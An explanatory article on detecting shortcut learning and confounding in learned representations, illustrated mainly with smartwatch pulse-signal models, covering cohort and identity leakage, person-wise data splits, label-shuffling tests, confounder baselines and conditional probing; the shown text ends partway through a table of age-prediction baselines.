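# How to detect shortcut learning in learned representations

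## What a shortcut is and why a good score does not rule one out

Shortcut learning happens when a model bases its answers on something that merely accompanies what its builders wanted it to detect. A model meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays may instead identify which hospital took them, and a model meant to recognize cows in photos may respond to the grass. The fault is hard to notice because a model with a shortcut can score as well as one without.

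Many smartwatches shine green light into the skin and measure how much returns, which varies with the amount of blood in the vessels. In *Large-scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals*, Abbaspourazad, Elachqar and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network at Apple on about 20 million one-minute recordings of this pulse signal from 141,207 people. The network turns each recording into 256 numbers. Such a list is called a representation, or embedding. It is a vector that a trained model computes from an input, and other people can build predictors on it.

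No single one of the 256 numbers has a label saying what it stands for. To find out what they contain, the researchers froze the network, averaged each person's vectors into one, and fitted a probe, which is a small predictor trained on a frozen representation. Their probes were linear:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₂₅₆z₂₅₆ + b

The z's are the numbers in the representation, and the weights w and the constant b come from fitting. Separate sets of weights predicted age, sex, and whether the person had reported heart disease. The researchers fitted the weights on some participants and ran a held-out test on others. For heart disease, the AUC was 0.874. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

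For a numerical target such as age, the usual measure is R², the share of the target's variance that a predictor explains. *Physiological Waveform Features Based Aging Clocks Associate with Cardiovascular Disease* (Pal, Barney and Cannesson, 2026) predicted surgical patients' ages from hand-designed features of the pulse wave, with an R² of 0.81 and a root-mean-square error of 7.53 years. Together, these imply that the patients' ages had a standard deviation of about 17.3 years, since 1 − (7.53/17.3)² ≈ 0.81.

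The heart disease score is harder to interpret if age can be predicted this well from the pulse. Arteries stiffen with age even in healthy people, which changes the shape of the pulse wave. For instance, a small notch after the main peak fades. In *Vascular age estimation using a consumer wearable sleep tracker*, a study of 160 healthy adults, the time the pulse took to climb to its peak, measured with a ring on the finger, correlated with age at 0.62. Older people also have more heart disease, so a probe could achieve much of its score by estimating age. The Apple representation contains the information needed to do this. A probe on the same 256 numbers predicted age with an average error of 3.19 years, and another predicted sex with an AUC of 0.993.

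### Why cross-validation misses it

The standard definition comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which calls a decision rule a shortcut if it scores well on the usual benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as those of real use. The paper reaches this definition by narrowing down the set of all possible rules. Some rules fit the training data. Of those, some fail on new data drawn at random from the same source, which is overfitting. The rules that do work on such data are shortcuts if they fail when the data change systematically. A few keep working, and the intended rule should be one of them.

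In their toy example, a network sorts pictures of stars and moons. In training, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. A simple network trained on these pictures does very well on new ones with the same layout, but drops to random guessing when the positions change, because it learned to classify by location. Classifying by shape would also have passed the original test, as would counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the intended rule, because that is a human judgement that the data need not contain.

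Cross-validation cannot rule out a shortcut either. It splits a dataset at random into, say, five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. This guards against a model that has only memorised its training cases. But Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026) point out in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* that all five parts come from the same pool, so a correlation that holds in the pool holds in every part. The Apple researchers put all of each participant's data on one side of the split, so their probes could not benefit from having seen the same person before, but the link between age and disease also holds for people the probes have never seen.

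Suppose a study has 2,000 people, half of them over 60. Heart disease affects 200 of the 1,000 older people and 40 of the 1,000 younger people. An irregular heartbeat shows up in half of those with the disease and a tenth of those without it, whatever their age. A rule that gives a high score to everyone over 60 and a low score to everyone else has an AUC of 0.69. A rule that does the same for an irregular heartbeat has an AUC of 0.70. Cross-validation would return roughly these figures in every fold, and collecting more people of the same kind would only make them more precise. But in a clinic where all the patients are over 60, the age rule's AUC falls to 0.50 while the heartbeat rule's stays at 0.70.

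Age does raise the risk of heart disease, so whether it counts as a shortcut here depends on the claim. A score driven by age has some value for ranking the general public by risk. It has very little value as evidence that the wrist pulse reveals heart disease, and a doctor who already knows the patient's age gains nothing from it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a survey of the field by Steinmann and colleagues (2024), distinguishes two kinds of correlation, and a predictor can use either as a shortcut. Some correlations exist in the world, such as the one between age and heart disease. Others arise from the way someone collected the data. For example, the heart patients in a study might happen to wear an older model of watch.

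The survey also clarifies the term "confounder". In causal analysis it means a common cause. Age is an example because it changes the pulse and raises the risk of disease. Machine learning papers often use the word more loosely. For detecting shortcuts, a confounder is any variable that is associated with both the input and the target and could produce the prediction without the claimed signal. This includes the model of watch as well as age.

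### The horse and the source tag

The problem is also known by an older name, the Clever Hans effect. Hans was a horse shown to the public in Berlin in the early 1900s, who answered questions in arithmetic, music and spelling by tapping a hoof. In 1904 an official commission looked for trickery and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions, as he describes in *Clever Hans* (1911). Hans got 90 to 100% of his responses right when the questioner knew the answer, but at most 10% when the questioner did not. With large blinders on, he got 89% right in the 56 trials where he could see the questioner and 6% in the 35 where he could not. He was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it when the taps reached the right number. Watching another hundred ordinary performances would not have revealed this, because the questioner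 always knew the answer and stood in view.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied the horse's name to trained models that rely on such accidental cues. They compared two image classifiers, both with excellent test accuracy on a public set of 9,963 photographs, and computed which pixels contributed most to each decision. One, a deep neural network, relied on the horse and rider to classify pictures of horses. The other, an older type of classifier, relied mainly on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag. Cutting out the tag significantly weakened the older classifier's "horse" decision but left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

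A model can be sound on one category and still use a shortcut on another. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that the researchers had added to make the pictures square, a shortcut that people inspecting its decisions one at a time had missed.

### Encoded, adding, used

Papers on shortcuts often run together three questions about a suspected confounder. In the pulse case they are:

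- Does the representation encode age, meaning that a probe can recover age from it?
- Does the representation add anything to age, meaning that prediction on held-out people improves when a predictor gets the representation as well as the person's age?
- Does the predictor use age, meaning that its output changes when the age information changes and everything else stays put?

Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, put the last of these formally. A classifier f with input O uses a quantity M if

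P(f(O) | do(M = m₁)) ≠ P(f(O) | do(M = m₂))

for some pair of values. The "do" means that someone sets M to the value, as opposed to finding cases where it already has that value. (Their word for what a probe can recover is "decodable"; they keep "encoded" for information that is present whether or not a given kind of probe can get at it.) Nobody can set a patient's age, of course. In practice researchers alter the part of the input or the representation that carries it and watch the score.

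The example of the 2,000 invented people shows how the answers differ. The table adds a predictor that gives two points for an irregular heartbeat and one point for being over 60.

| Representation holds | Predictor relies on | Encodes age? | Adds to age? | Uses age? | AUC, everyone | AUC, over 60 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Age | Yes | No | Yes | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Age and rhythm | Rhythm | Yes | Yes | No | 0.70 | 0.70 |
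| Age and rhythm | Both | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Rhythm | Rhythm | Barely | Yes | No | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A representation can encode age even when the predictor on top does not use it. Su and Zhang prove the general point with an example in which the representation holds M and an unrelated quantity Z, and the classifier uses only the sign of Z. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reviews research showing that clinical models often encode age or sex, but that this does not always drive unfair predictions.

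The last row includes "barely" because heart disease is more common among the older people, and so are irregular beats (18% against 11.6%). A probe for age would reach an AUC of 0.53 using rhythm alone. Any real sign of an age-related disease will similarly contain some information about age.

The table has no row in which the predictor uses age but the representation does not encode it. A linear probe can still give that result when the predictor is nonlinear. For example, suppose two numbers in a representation are both high or both low in men, while in women one is high and the other low, in either order. If all four patterns are equally common, no weighted sum of the two numbers separates the sexes, but a small neural network easily can.

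The row where the predictor relies on both matters most for reading published results. Abbaspourazad and colleagues built a baseline predictor that uses only the suspected confounders, chosen from age, sex, body mass index, ethnicity and heart rate. For heart disease, the baseline scored 0.844 and the pulse representation scored 0.874. They write that such results give them confidence that the encoder is "not simply using heart rate and demographics" as a shortcut. The comparison is good evidence that the representation holds something the baseline lacks, but it doesn't show how much of the 0.874 rests on age. A predictor that relied heavily on age and a little on something else would produce the same pattern. For cancer, the representation scored 0.799 and the baseline 0.802, so the comparison doesn't show that the representation adds anything.

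Pal and colleagues have separate evidence that the pulse carries information beyond age. They compared patients whose age, as predicted from their pulse, was at least six years above their actual age with patients whose predicted age was close to correct. After adjustment for actual age and sex, the first group had 1.87 times the odds of cardiovascular disease. So the pulse probably contains a real signal that a heart disease predictor could use besides age, at least among surgical patients at one centre. Each predictor still has to be tested to find out whether it uses that signal or relies on age.

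### One representation, many predictors

The Apple network was trained without diagnoses. It used contrastive learning, which meant it had to give similar vectors to two recordings from the same person and dissimilar vectors to recordings from different people. Anything that stays fixed within a person and differs between people helps with that task, and age and sex are obvious candidates. When the matching pairs were instead two distorted copies of a single recording, the error in predicting age rose from 3.19 to 6.60 years, and the AUC for sex fell from 0.993 to 0.870. Pairing by person made the representation generally more useful for health targets, but it also made the representation encode the confounders more strongly.

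A shortcut in an ordinary classifier affects one task, but a shortcut in a representation trained without labels can affect many, and the people who build on that representation may know little about where it came from. Abbaspourazad and colleagues fitted probes for more than 40 conditions, medications and habits to the same 256 numbers. *Benchmarking Open-Source PPG Foundation Models for Biological Age Prediction* (2026) tests several published pulse models without training them further, including one that learned from just 120 people. Any predictor built on that model can now use whatever was peculiar about those 120. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) describes how predictors inherit shortcuts from image models trained without labels. In one example, a COVID-19 classifier had 88.6% accuracy overall but a 40% false positive rate on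 the X-rays from one of its two sources.

Steinmann and colleagues sort methods for detecting shortcuts into four groups. The first group analyzes how models learn and perform, assuming that shortcuts are easier to learn than the real signal. The second perturbs the data and measures the change in performance, which generally requires a person who knows the domain well enough to say what to perturb. The third computes explanations, such as maps of influential pixels, for an expert to judge. The fourth models the causes behind the data.

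## Choosing the suspected confounders and splitting the data

With any of these methods, it helps to know what to look for, so researchers first write down the claim and then list what else could produce the score. A testable claim names the signal, the target and the people it covers. One example is "The shape of the pulse wave at the wrist distinguishes people with heart disease from people without it, including people the model has never seen."

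As with age, whether heart rate counts as a confounder depends on the claim. Any pulse recording contains the heart rate, which can be found by counting the peaks. If a probe gets its whole heart disease score from heart rate, the claim about the shape of the wave is false. But if the claim is only that the watch can identify people who are likely to be ill, heart rate is a legitimate signal. Likewise, in an example from *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, the background of a photograph is a shortcut for telling landbirds from waterbirds but the relevant feature for sorting the pictures by habitat.

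### What else could produce the score

Demographics are usually the first confounders to consider. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning Discovery of Demographic Biomarkers in Echocardiography*, trained networks to predict from ultrasound videos of the heart whether a patient was white, and varied how strongly race correlated with sex in the data. With equal shares of men in both groups, the AUC was 0.57. As they made the white group more male and the other group more female, it rose to 0.84, about the same as for predicting sex itself. When the target was sex, the AUC stayed between 0.81 and 0.83 however strongly sex correlated with race. An easily detected confounder seems to affect predictions most when the target is hard to detect.

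A network may also be relying on a simple measurement such as heart rate. *Benchmarking Open-Source PPG Foundation Models for Biological Age Prediction* tested this for age prediction in 906 people. Guessing the average age for everyone gave a mean error of 11.91 years, and a predictor using heart rate and its variability only reduced this to 11.49. Heart rate therefore can't explain much of the age prediction from those ten-second recordings, although it could matter far more for another target.

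A model can also predict the label from details of the hospital and its equipment. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* describes a hip fracture detector that was helped by information about the scanner model and which scans staff had marked "urgent". A pneumonia detector learned to associate the disease with portable X-ray machines, which hospitals use for patients who are too ill to move.

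Recording conditions can differ between groups even when the machine is the same. Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, give the example of predicting age from brain scans. Older people move more in the scanner, and movement changes the images systematically, so a model could estimate age from the movement. *Smartwatch Photoplethysmography-Derived Heart Age via ECG-Guided Cross-Modal Pretraining as a Digital Biomarker* (2026) treats how a person wears the smartwatch, motion, skin contact and surrounding temperature as sources of random error. They become confounders if, say, researchers record patients in a warm clinic and healthy volunteers at home.

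Treatment is an easily overlooked confounder. Surgeons draw on the skin around a suspicious mole, and *Key challenges* reports that such markings raised a network's melanoma scores. Drugs can have a similar effect. *Breath biopsy of breast cancer using sensor array signals and machine learning* found that including 40 people with a history of chemotherapy had a moderate impact on the accuracy of a breath test. In the pulse example, many heart patients take beta blockers, which slow the heart. A probe that detects the drug's effect would do well on diagnosed patients but miss people with undiagnosed disease.

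The last suspected confounder is the identity of the person. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, classifiers trained on some of each child's movements could tell with perfect accuracy which child had made the others. If the training data include a child's diagnosis, a model that recognizes the child can predict the diagnosis without learning anything about autism.

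### Sorting the suspects by cause

A causal diagram helps to decide what to do about each suspect. An arrow from A to B means that changing A would change B. Three arrangements cover most cases:

| Arrangement | Diagram | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | heart disease ← age → pulse | Compare people of the same age |
| Mediator | heart disease → heart rate → pulse | Depends on the claim |
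| Selection effect | heart disease → joins the study ← watch model | Change the recruitment, or compare people with the same watch |

Comparing people of the same age removes the contribution of age and leaves any effect that the disease itself has on the pulse.

A mediator is a step on the path from the disease to the signal, so controlling for it can remove the effect that the researchers wanted to find. Suppose a study has 1,000 people with heart disease and 1,000 without. The disease speeds up the heart, so 600 of the ill people have a fast pulse but only 200 of the healthy ones do. A detector that responds only to a fast pulse has an AUC of 0.70. If the researchers choose a test set with the same share of fast pulses in both groups, the AUC drops to 0.50. That is the right result for a claim about the shape of the pulse wave, but it is badly misleading for a claim that the detector can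 identify illness, because the disease changed the pulse and the detector picked up that change.

Controlling for a mediator can also create a signal that wasn't there. Suppose instead that either heart disease or poor fitness is enough to give someone a fast pulse, and that half of each group is unfit. The people with a fast pulse are then all 1,000 ill people, half of them unfit, and the 500 healthy people who are unfit. In this subset, a model that detects only fitness could separate the ill from the healthy with an AUC of 0.75, even though fitness had no connection with the disease in the full study. Researchers who want to hold heart rate fixed should therefore also measure the other things that affect it.

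Heart rate may fit more than one row of the table. Smoking can raise both heart rate and the risk of disease, so part of the association comes from a common cause, while beta blockers lower the heart rate of diagnosed patients. When the diagram is uncertain, it is better to report the score both with and without controlling for heart rate, and to state which claim each score relates to.

Selection effects come from how people or recordings enter the data, as when the heart patients in a study happen to wear an older watch. *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications* used brain scans from 122 people with HIV, aged 51 on average, and 223 healthy controls, aged 45 on average. A network could use signs of ageing to help tell the groups apart, and how well this works depends on which controls the researchers recruit. Symptoms can also affect who enrols, as in a study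 of COVID-19 and recorded coughs.

### Predicting the cohort first

Researchers often pool data from several studies, or cohorts, to get enough patients. In a 2026 article in *Biomedical Signal Processing and Control*, Mørch-Pedersen, Nørregaard and Graff tested whether a network could identify which cohort an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, came from. They used 70,075 recordings from four Danish cohorts and the UK Biobank, a large British health study. With five-fold cross-validation, the network identified the right cohort 93.4% of the time. Its F1 score, which depends less on the relative sizes of the cohorts, was 77.1%, so it probably did worse on the smaller cohorts.

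The researchers couldn't trace this ability to the ECG device, the software, or the participants' age, sex or other illnesses, so someone who had controlled for all of these might still have had a problem. The cohort label is useful because it also captures differences between cohorts that nobody thought to list.

A model's ability to recognise the cohort does harm only in some circumstances. Mørch-Pedersen and colleagues found no bias when the outcome was equally common in every cohort, or when it was easy to detect from the ECG, as sex is. The bias appeared for outcomes that were hard to detect, such as diabetes, and unevenly distributed across cohorts. This fits what Duffy and colleagues saw with race and sex.

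Suppose two cohorts have 1,000 people each, and 200 people in the first and 50 in the second have diabetes. A model that gives everyone in the first cohort a high score and everyone in the second a low one has an AUC of 0.67, because the first cohort contains 80% of the people with diabetes but only 46% of those without it. If both cohorts had the same rate of diabetes, the AUC would be 0.50.

The ECG study recommends training a baseline model to separate the cohorts, to see how strong the confounding could be. For a learned representation, this baseline is a probe that predicts the cohort. If the probe succeeds and disease rates differ between the cohorts, the next step is to calculate the score for predicting the disease from the predicted cohort alone, as in the example.

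### How a model can recognise the person

Identity leakage happens when recordings of the same person are in both the training and test sets. If a study has 100 pulse recordings from each person and randomly puts 80% of all recordings in the training set, nearly everyone will have about 80 recordings in training and 20 in the test set. Each person's recordings resemble one another, because their arteries, skin and way of wearing a watch don't change much from day to day. The model can therefore learn to match one person's pattern to the label "heart disease" and repeat the label when that pattern appears in the test set. It gets the answer right without having learned anything that would help with a new patient.

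Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, illustrate this with four imaginary people who each always walk at the same speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide to the disease here, and a model tested on people it hasn't seen is roughly 50% accurate. But if there are ten recordings of each person and they are split at random, accuracy is 100%, because the training data already include recordings of the people in the test set. For example, only one person walks at 0.4 metres per second, and that person is already labelled healthy in the training data.

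They then compared the two kinds of split on real data. Thirty people carried a phone while sitting, standing, walking, using stairs and lying down, and a classifier predicted the activity from the phone's motion sensors. With a record-wise split, which assigns recordings at random, the error was about 2% whether the data came from two people or thirty. With a person-wise split, which puts all of a person's recordings in either the training set or the test set, the error was 27% with two people and fell to about 7% with thirty.

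Real data can't show which estimate is closer to the truth, so the researchers also simulated a study in which they could generate new people at will. Each measurement was a sum:

value = a·β + b·u + c·v + d·ε

Here β is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, u is an offset fixed for each person, v changes with every recording, and ε is a small term common to everyone. When there were few people, increasing b steeply raised the person-wise error but not the record-wise error, because the record-wise training data already contained each person's u. On ten new simulated people, the true error was close to the person-wise estimate and far above the record-wise one.

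The record-wise split was common at the time. Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on medical predictions from phones and wearable sensors, and 28 of them used it. The median error was 5.6% in papers with a record-wise split and 13.0% in the others, but this comparison is rough because the papers covered different problems.

### Measuring the leak by shuffling diagnoses

Max Little, a mathematician who reviewed the paper, offered another explanation for the gap. If one patient shows the disease in an unusual way, holding out that patient removes part of the pattern from the training data. The model then underfits, and the person-wise split may overestimate its error. On this view, a gap in error between the two splits doesn't prove that the model recognises people.

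Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, devised a test that can distinguish the two explanations:

1. Shuffle the diagnoses among people, giving all of one person's recordings the same new label.
2. Split the recordings at random, train on the shuffled labels, and compute the AUC on the test recordings.
3. Repeat this many times and take the median AUC.

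The shuffled labels have no real connection with the disease, so a median AUC clearly above 0.5 shows that the model is recognising people. The researchers can compare these runs with the AUC for the true diagnoses. If many shuffled runs do equally well, there is no evidence that the model has learned about the disease.

In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (2019), the same group applied the test to a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease. For voice recordings from 22 people, half of them with the disease, the AUCs with shuffled diagnoses centred on 0.95. The AUC with the true diagnoses fell in the middle of their distribution, so the classifier had apparently learned to recognise the speakers and little or nothing about Parkinson's. A classifier based on how 22 people tapped the screen also recognised individuals, but it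 did better with the true diagnoses than with nearly all the shuffled ones. Leakage shrank as the number of people grew, because individuals became harder to tell apart.

Little was partly right, since the group did find signs of underfitting with person-wise splits. But underfitting can't produce an AUC of 0.95 on shuffled diagnoses, and the remedy for underfitting is to recruit more people. The test requires each person to have a single label, so it doesn't directly apply to labels such as sleep stage, which changes during the night.

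### Leakage in recent models

Large pretrained models have not made the problem go away. Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, studied three networks that had learned from thousands of hours of unlabelled EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. One public dataset has 70 recordings from 17 people with high or low stress. An earlier evaluation, in which the same people appeared in training and test, had reported a balanced accuracy of 0.90 for detecting stress. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each class, so guessing gives 0.5. With person-wise splits, the three networks scored between 0.43 and 0.50. (The 0.90 was also the best of four random splits, and the worst gave 0.67.)

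People were very easy to recognise from the frozen representations. In another of the datasets, with 36 people, a linear probe identified the person from five seconds of EEG with a balanced accuracy between 70.5% and 99.5%, depending on the network, compared with less than 3% for guessing. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026) also tested whether recognition lasts over time. The score for matching EEG to the right person in a reference set was 0.916, and still 0.816 when the recordings were separated in time. The Apple pulse network probably also makes people easy to recognise, because its training rewarded similar vectors for recordings of the same person.

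*Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG From Methods to Clinical Translation* (2026) describes the same problem in models that estimate blood pressure from the pulse. In one comparison, the models appeared far more accurate with random splits than with person-wise splits. On new people, most were only modestly better than always predicting the training set's average blood pressure, and some were no better.

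Leakage can also affect which model seems best, because a split that puts the same people in the training and test sets can favour whichever model is best at recognising them. This is a risk even when the aim is just to compare models within a defined population, a case where *A wearable electrical hemodynamic imaging ring* (2026) argues that such a split may be appropriate. In *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG*, a study of 121 children, classifiers using hand-designed features lost more than 24 percentage points of accuracy under a person-wise split, while a small neural network still reached 72.7%.

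### Choosing the split

Saeb and colleagues and Little's co-author Gaël Varoquaux agree that the split should follow from the intended use:

| Claim | What the test set should contain |
|---|---|
| The model can diagnose new people | People with no recordings in the training data |
| The model can follow a known patient over time | Later recordings of people in the training data |
| The model works at other hospitals | Hospitals with no recordings in the training data |

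A random split is still wrong for a known patient, because it lets the model use later recordings to predict earlier ones. Neighbouring recordings also share temporary conditions. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) mentions slow drifts and changes in electrode conductivity, and recommends splitting one person's data by session or block. In pulse research, the test data may even overlap with the training data. *Reassessing the Feasibility of PPG-Based Non-Invasive Blood Glucose Level Estimation* (2026) compares several splits, including a random one that can put overlapping stretches of a single recording in both the training and test sets.

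With a learned representation, the pretraining data also needs checking, because the network may have trained on people who later appear in the test. *Wavelet-Driven Masked Multiscale Reconstruction for PPG Foundation Models* (2026) prevents this by excluding everyone in the pretraining data from all the probing experiments. Researchers who use someone else's network can do the same only if its developers disclose whose recordings they used.

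The variation in accuracy from person to person is also worth reporting. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 30 people and 20 EEG-like segments per person. Accuracy is 97.0% when segments from the same person appear in both the training and test sets. It is 71.0% when the model is tested only on people it wasn't trained on, with accuracy for individual people ranging from 50% to 95%.

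### What a person-wise split leaves open

As with the Apple probes, a person-wise split does not remove confounding by age or other traits that correlate with the diagnosis. Little's worry was that readers would trust a confounded result because the researchers had used the recommended split. Lin and colleagues raise the same problem for EEG, where high accuracy on new people could reflect a sign of the disease, stable personal traits that happen to correlate with the diagnosis in that group, or both.

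Recording each person in both states avoids much of this. In the dataset of 36 people, everyone provided one recording at rest and one while doing mental arithmetic. Each person appears once under each label, so knowing their identity, age or sex doesn't help predict the label. The order of the recordings could still be a confounder if everyone rests first. This design isn't available for dementia, because a patient can't provide a recording without the disease. Lin and colleagues conclude that no recording protocol can separate such a diagnosis from identity, and that researchers need outside physiological evidence that the features reflect the disease.

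## Comparing the representation with demographics and heart rate alone

Once researchers have a list of suspected confounders, they can measure how well those confounders predict the target by themselves and whether the representation improves on that. The design needs three predictors of the same kind, all with the same training and test people:

- B gets only the confounders, such as age, sex and heart rate.
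- H gets only the representation.
- B+H gets both.

*Predicting cardiovascular disease risk using photoplethysmography and deep learning* (Weng, Baur and colleagues at Google, 2024) ran all three. The task was to predict who in the UK Biobank would have a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiovascular death within ten years. A network turned each person's pulse recording into a representation, which the researchers compressed to five numbers. The test set was 54,856 people from three recruitment sites not used for training, and 1,451 of them had such an event. The researchers scored each predictor with the C-statistic, which is similar to the AUC but for events that happen over time. It is the share of comparable pairs in which the person who had the event sooner also had the higher predicted risk.

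| Comparison | What it measures | Google's result |
|---|---|---|
| B against guessing | How far the confounders go alone | 0.691 against 0.5 |
| H against B | Which is the better predictor alone | 0.627 against 0.691 |
| B+H against B | What the representation adds | 0.711 against 0.691 |
| B+H against H | What the confounders add | 0.711 against 0.627 |

B here was age, sex and smoking. H scores 0.064 lower than B, but adding it to B raises the score by 0.020 because the pulse contains information that age, sex and smoking don't. Comparing only H with B would therefore understate the value of the pulse.

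If H instead outperforms B, then given enough data, adding H to B improves performance by at least the same margin, because a predictor using both can ignore the confounders. But that whole margin can come from age if the baseline measures age badly.

Google's comparison is flawed because the combined predictor received heart rate and the baseline didn't. The gain of 0.020 therefore reflects both heart rate and the shape of the pulse. Shape probably accounts for much of the gain, since the five pulse numbers correlated only weakly with heart rate (between −0.04 and 0.18), but a baseline that included heart rate would have shown how much. Against a fuller baseline that also included body mass index (BMI) and blood pressure, the gain was 0.010.

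### Making the comparison fair

Two predictors tend to make mistakes on the same people, so separate confidence intervals exaggerate the uncertainty about the gap between them. Google's fuller baseline scored 0.709 (95% interval 0.697 to 0.722), and the smaller one scored 0.691 (0.679 to 0.704). The interval for the difference ran from 0.013 to 0.022, which excludes zero even though the two separate intervals overlap.

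DeLong's test is the usual way to compare the AUCs of two predictors tested on the same people. It pairs every ill person with every healthy one and computes, for each person, the share of their pairs that each predictor ranks correctly. It then estimates the uncertainty in the difference between the AUCs from how these shares vary together across people. The standard version treats every test case as independent, which is wrong if some people contribute several recordings.

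Bootstrapping by person avoids that problem:

1. Draw people at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. Include all the recordings of each person drawn.
2. Compute the scores of B and B+H on this sample and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

This measures the uncertainty from which people are in the test set. To include the uncertainty from training, researchers also have to refit the predictors.

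A study of peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the legs, shows why the choice of pair matters. *Development and validation of a digital biomarker for peripheral artery disease* (Ramsis, Fascetti and colleagues, 2026) used 5,237 four-second pulse recordings from the toes of 2,362 patients. Its 78 pulse features were hand-crafted, but the study design works the same way for a learned representation.

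| Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, race and ethnicity | 0.582 |
| These plus other illnesses and smoking | 0.674 |
| Pulse | 0.831 |
| Pulse plus all the clinical data | 0.848 |

The researchers ran DeLong's test on the last two rows and found a significant difference (p < 0.001), which is evidence that clinical data improve on the pulse. The second and fourth rows show that the pulse also clearly improves on clinical data. They differ by 0.174, and their ranges across the ten test folds don't come close to overlapping.

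Some of that gap comes from the study's design. Doctors had already referred all these patients on suspicion of the disease, so the ill and the healthy resembled each other. Patients with severe disease were 73.0 years old on average and healthy ones 68.2. Ramsis and colleagues say that demographics and other illnesses might help more in the general population. The study also diagnosed each leg separately. A patient's age and smoking history are the same for both legs, so the clinical baseline can't distinguish a diseased leg from a healthy one in the same patient.

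The representation and the confounders also need equal tuning effort. If the representation gets a neural network and the confounders get a linear model, part of the performance gap is due to the network. Ramsis and colleagues used a linear classifier throughout, but they chose their 78 pulse features from 1,525 candidates by how informative each was about the diagnosis. They seem to have done this before splitting the data into folds, which would slightly favour the pulse features.

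Extra inputs can also lower the combined predictor's score. A common way to prevent overfitting is to penalise large weights, and a penalty strong enough for hundreds of representation numbers may also shrink the weight on age. In one Apple study, two representations scored 0.882 and 0.881 for peripheral artery disease separately but 0.872 together. Google's researchers reduced this risk by compressing the representation to five numbers. Another solution is to train a predictor on the representation alone, then add its single score to the confounders. The scores must come from people who weren't in the first predictor's training data, or they will look more reliable than they are.

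### Conditional probing

The comparison of B+H with B has a formal version in research on language models. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, wanted to know which layers of a language model encode a word's part of speech. Their baseline was the word itself, without its context. This is a strong baseline because most words nearly always have the same part of speech. Now imagine a representation that encodes the part of speech only for ambiguous words, such as "run". It would score far below the baseline, yet it would contain exactly what the baseline lacks. Their measure gives it credit:

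added value = Perf([B; H]) − Perf([B; 0])

The brackets mean the two vectors are joined end to end. The 0 is a vector of zeros that keeps the probe the same size when the representation is absent. Perf is performance on held-out data, which Hewitt and colleagues measure with log-loss (lower is better). The log-loss for one case is −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave to the true answer, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 1 bit and 90% gives 0.15 bits. The added value is then the drop in average log-loss from B to B+H.

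In the invented study of 2,000 people from the first section, heart disease affected 20% of the older half and 4% of the younger half. Half of the people with heart disease had an irregular heartbeat, as did a tenth of those without it. Suppose the representation contains only the heartbeat's rhythm.

| Predictor gets | Average log-loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (12% risk for everyone) | 0.529 |
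| Age group (B) | 0.482 |
| Rhythm (H) | 0.457 |
| Both (B+H) | 0.416 |

H leads B by 0.025 bits, but this understates the contribution of the rhythm because H is used without age. B+H improves on B by 0.066 bits. If the representation had contained only the age group, B+H would have stayed at 0.482, the same as B.

Hewitt and colleagues call this quantity usable information. Ordinary information theory counts whatever is present in a signal, however hard it is to extract. By that standard, an encrypted document says as much about its topic as the readable version, since unlimited computing power could decrypt it. A neural network can't add any information about the target that wasn't in its input, but it can make the information much easier to read. Usable information counts only what a chosen family of predictors, such as linear probes, can extract:

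usable information beyond B = L(B) − L(B, H)

L is the lowest expected log-loss that any predictor in the family can reach with those inputs.

Conditional probing changed a conclusion about ELMo, an early language model with two layers above its word vectors. Subtracting the baseline's score from the representation's gave 0.20 bits about part of speech in the first layer and 0.16 in the second, so the information seemed to decrease between layers. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, a smaller drop. Most of what the second layer lost was information that the word itself already provides. RoBERTa, a later model with twelve layers, showed the same pattern.

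The results also give a rough idea of the error in such figures. For sentiment in ELMo's first layer, conditional probing gave 0.17 bits and plain subtraction gave 0.18. With perfect fitting, the conditional figure would be at least as high as the other, so a difference of 0.01 bits is too small to mean much.

### How good are the published baselines?

*Benchmarking Open-Source PPG Foundation Models for Biological Age Prediction* has an unusually full set of baselines. It gives these mean errors for predicting the ages of 906 surgical patients:

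| Inputs | Mean error (years) |
|---|---|
| None (average age for everyone) | 11.91 |
| Heart rate | 11.83 |
| Demographics: sex, BMI, height, weight and blood pressure | 10.04 |
| Demographics, heart rate and its variability | 9.59 |
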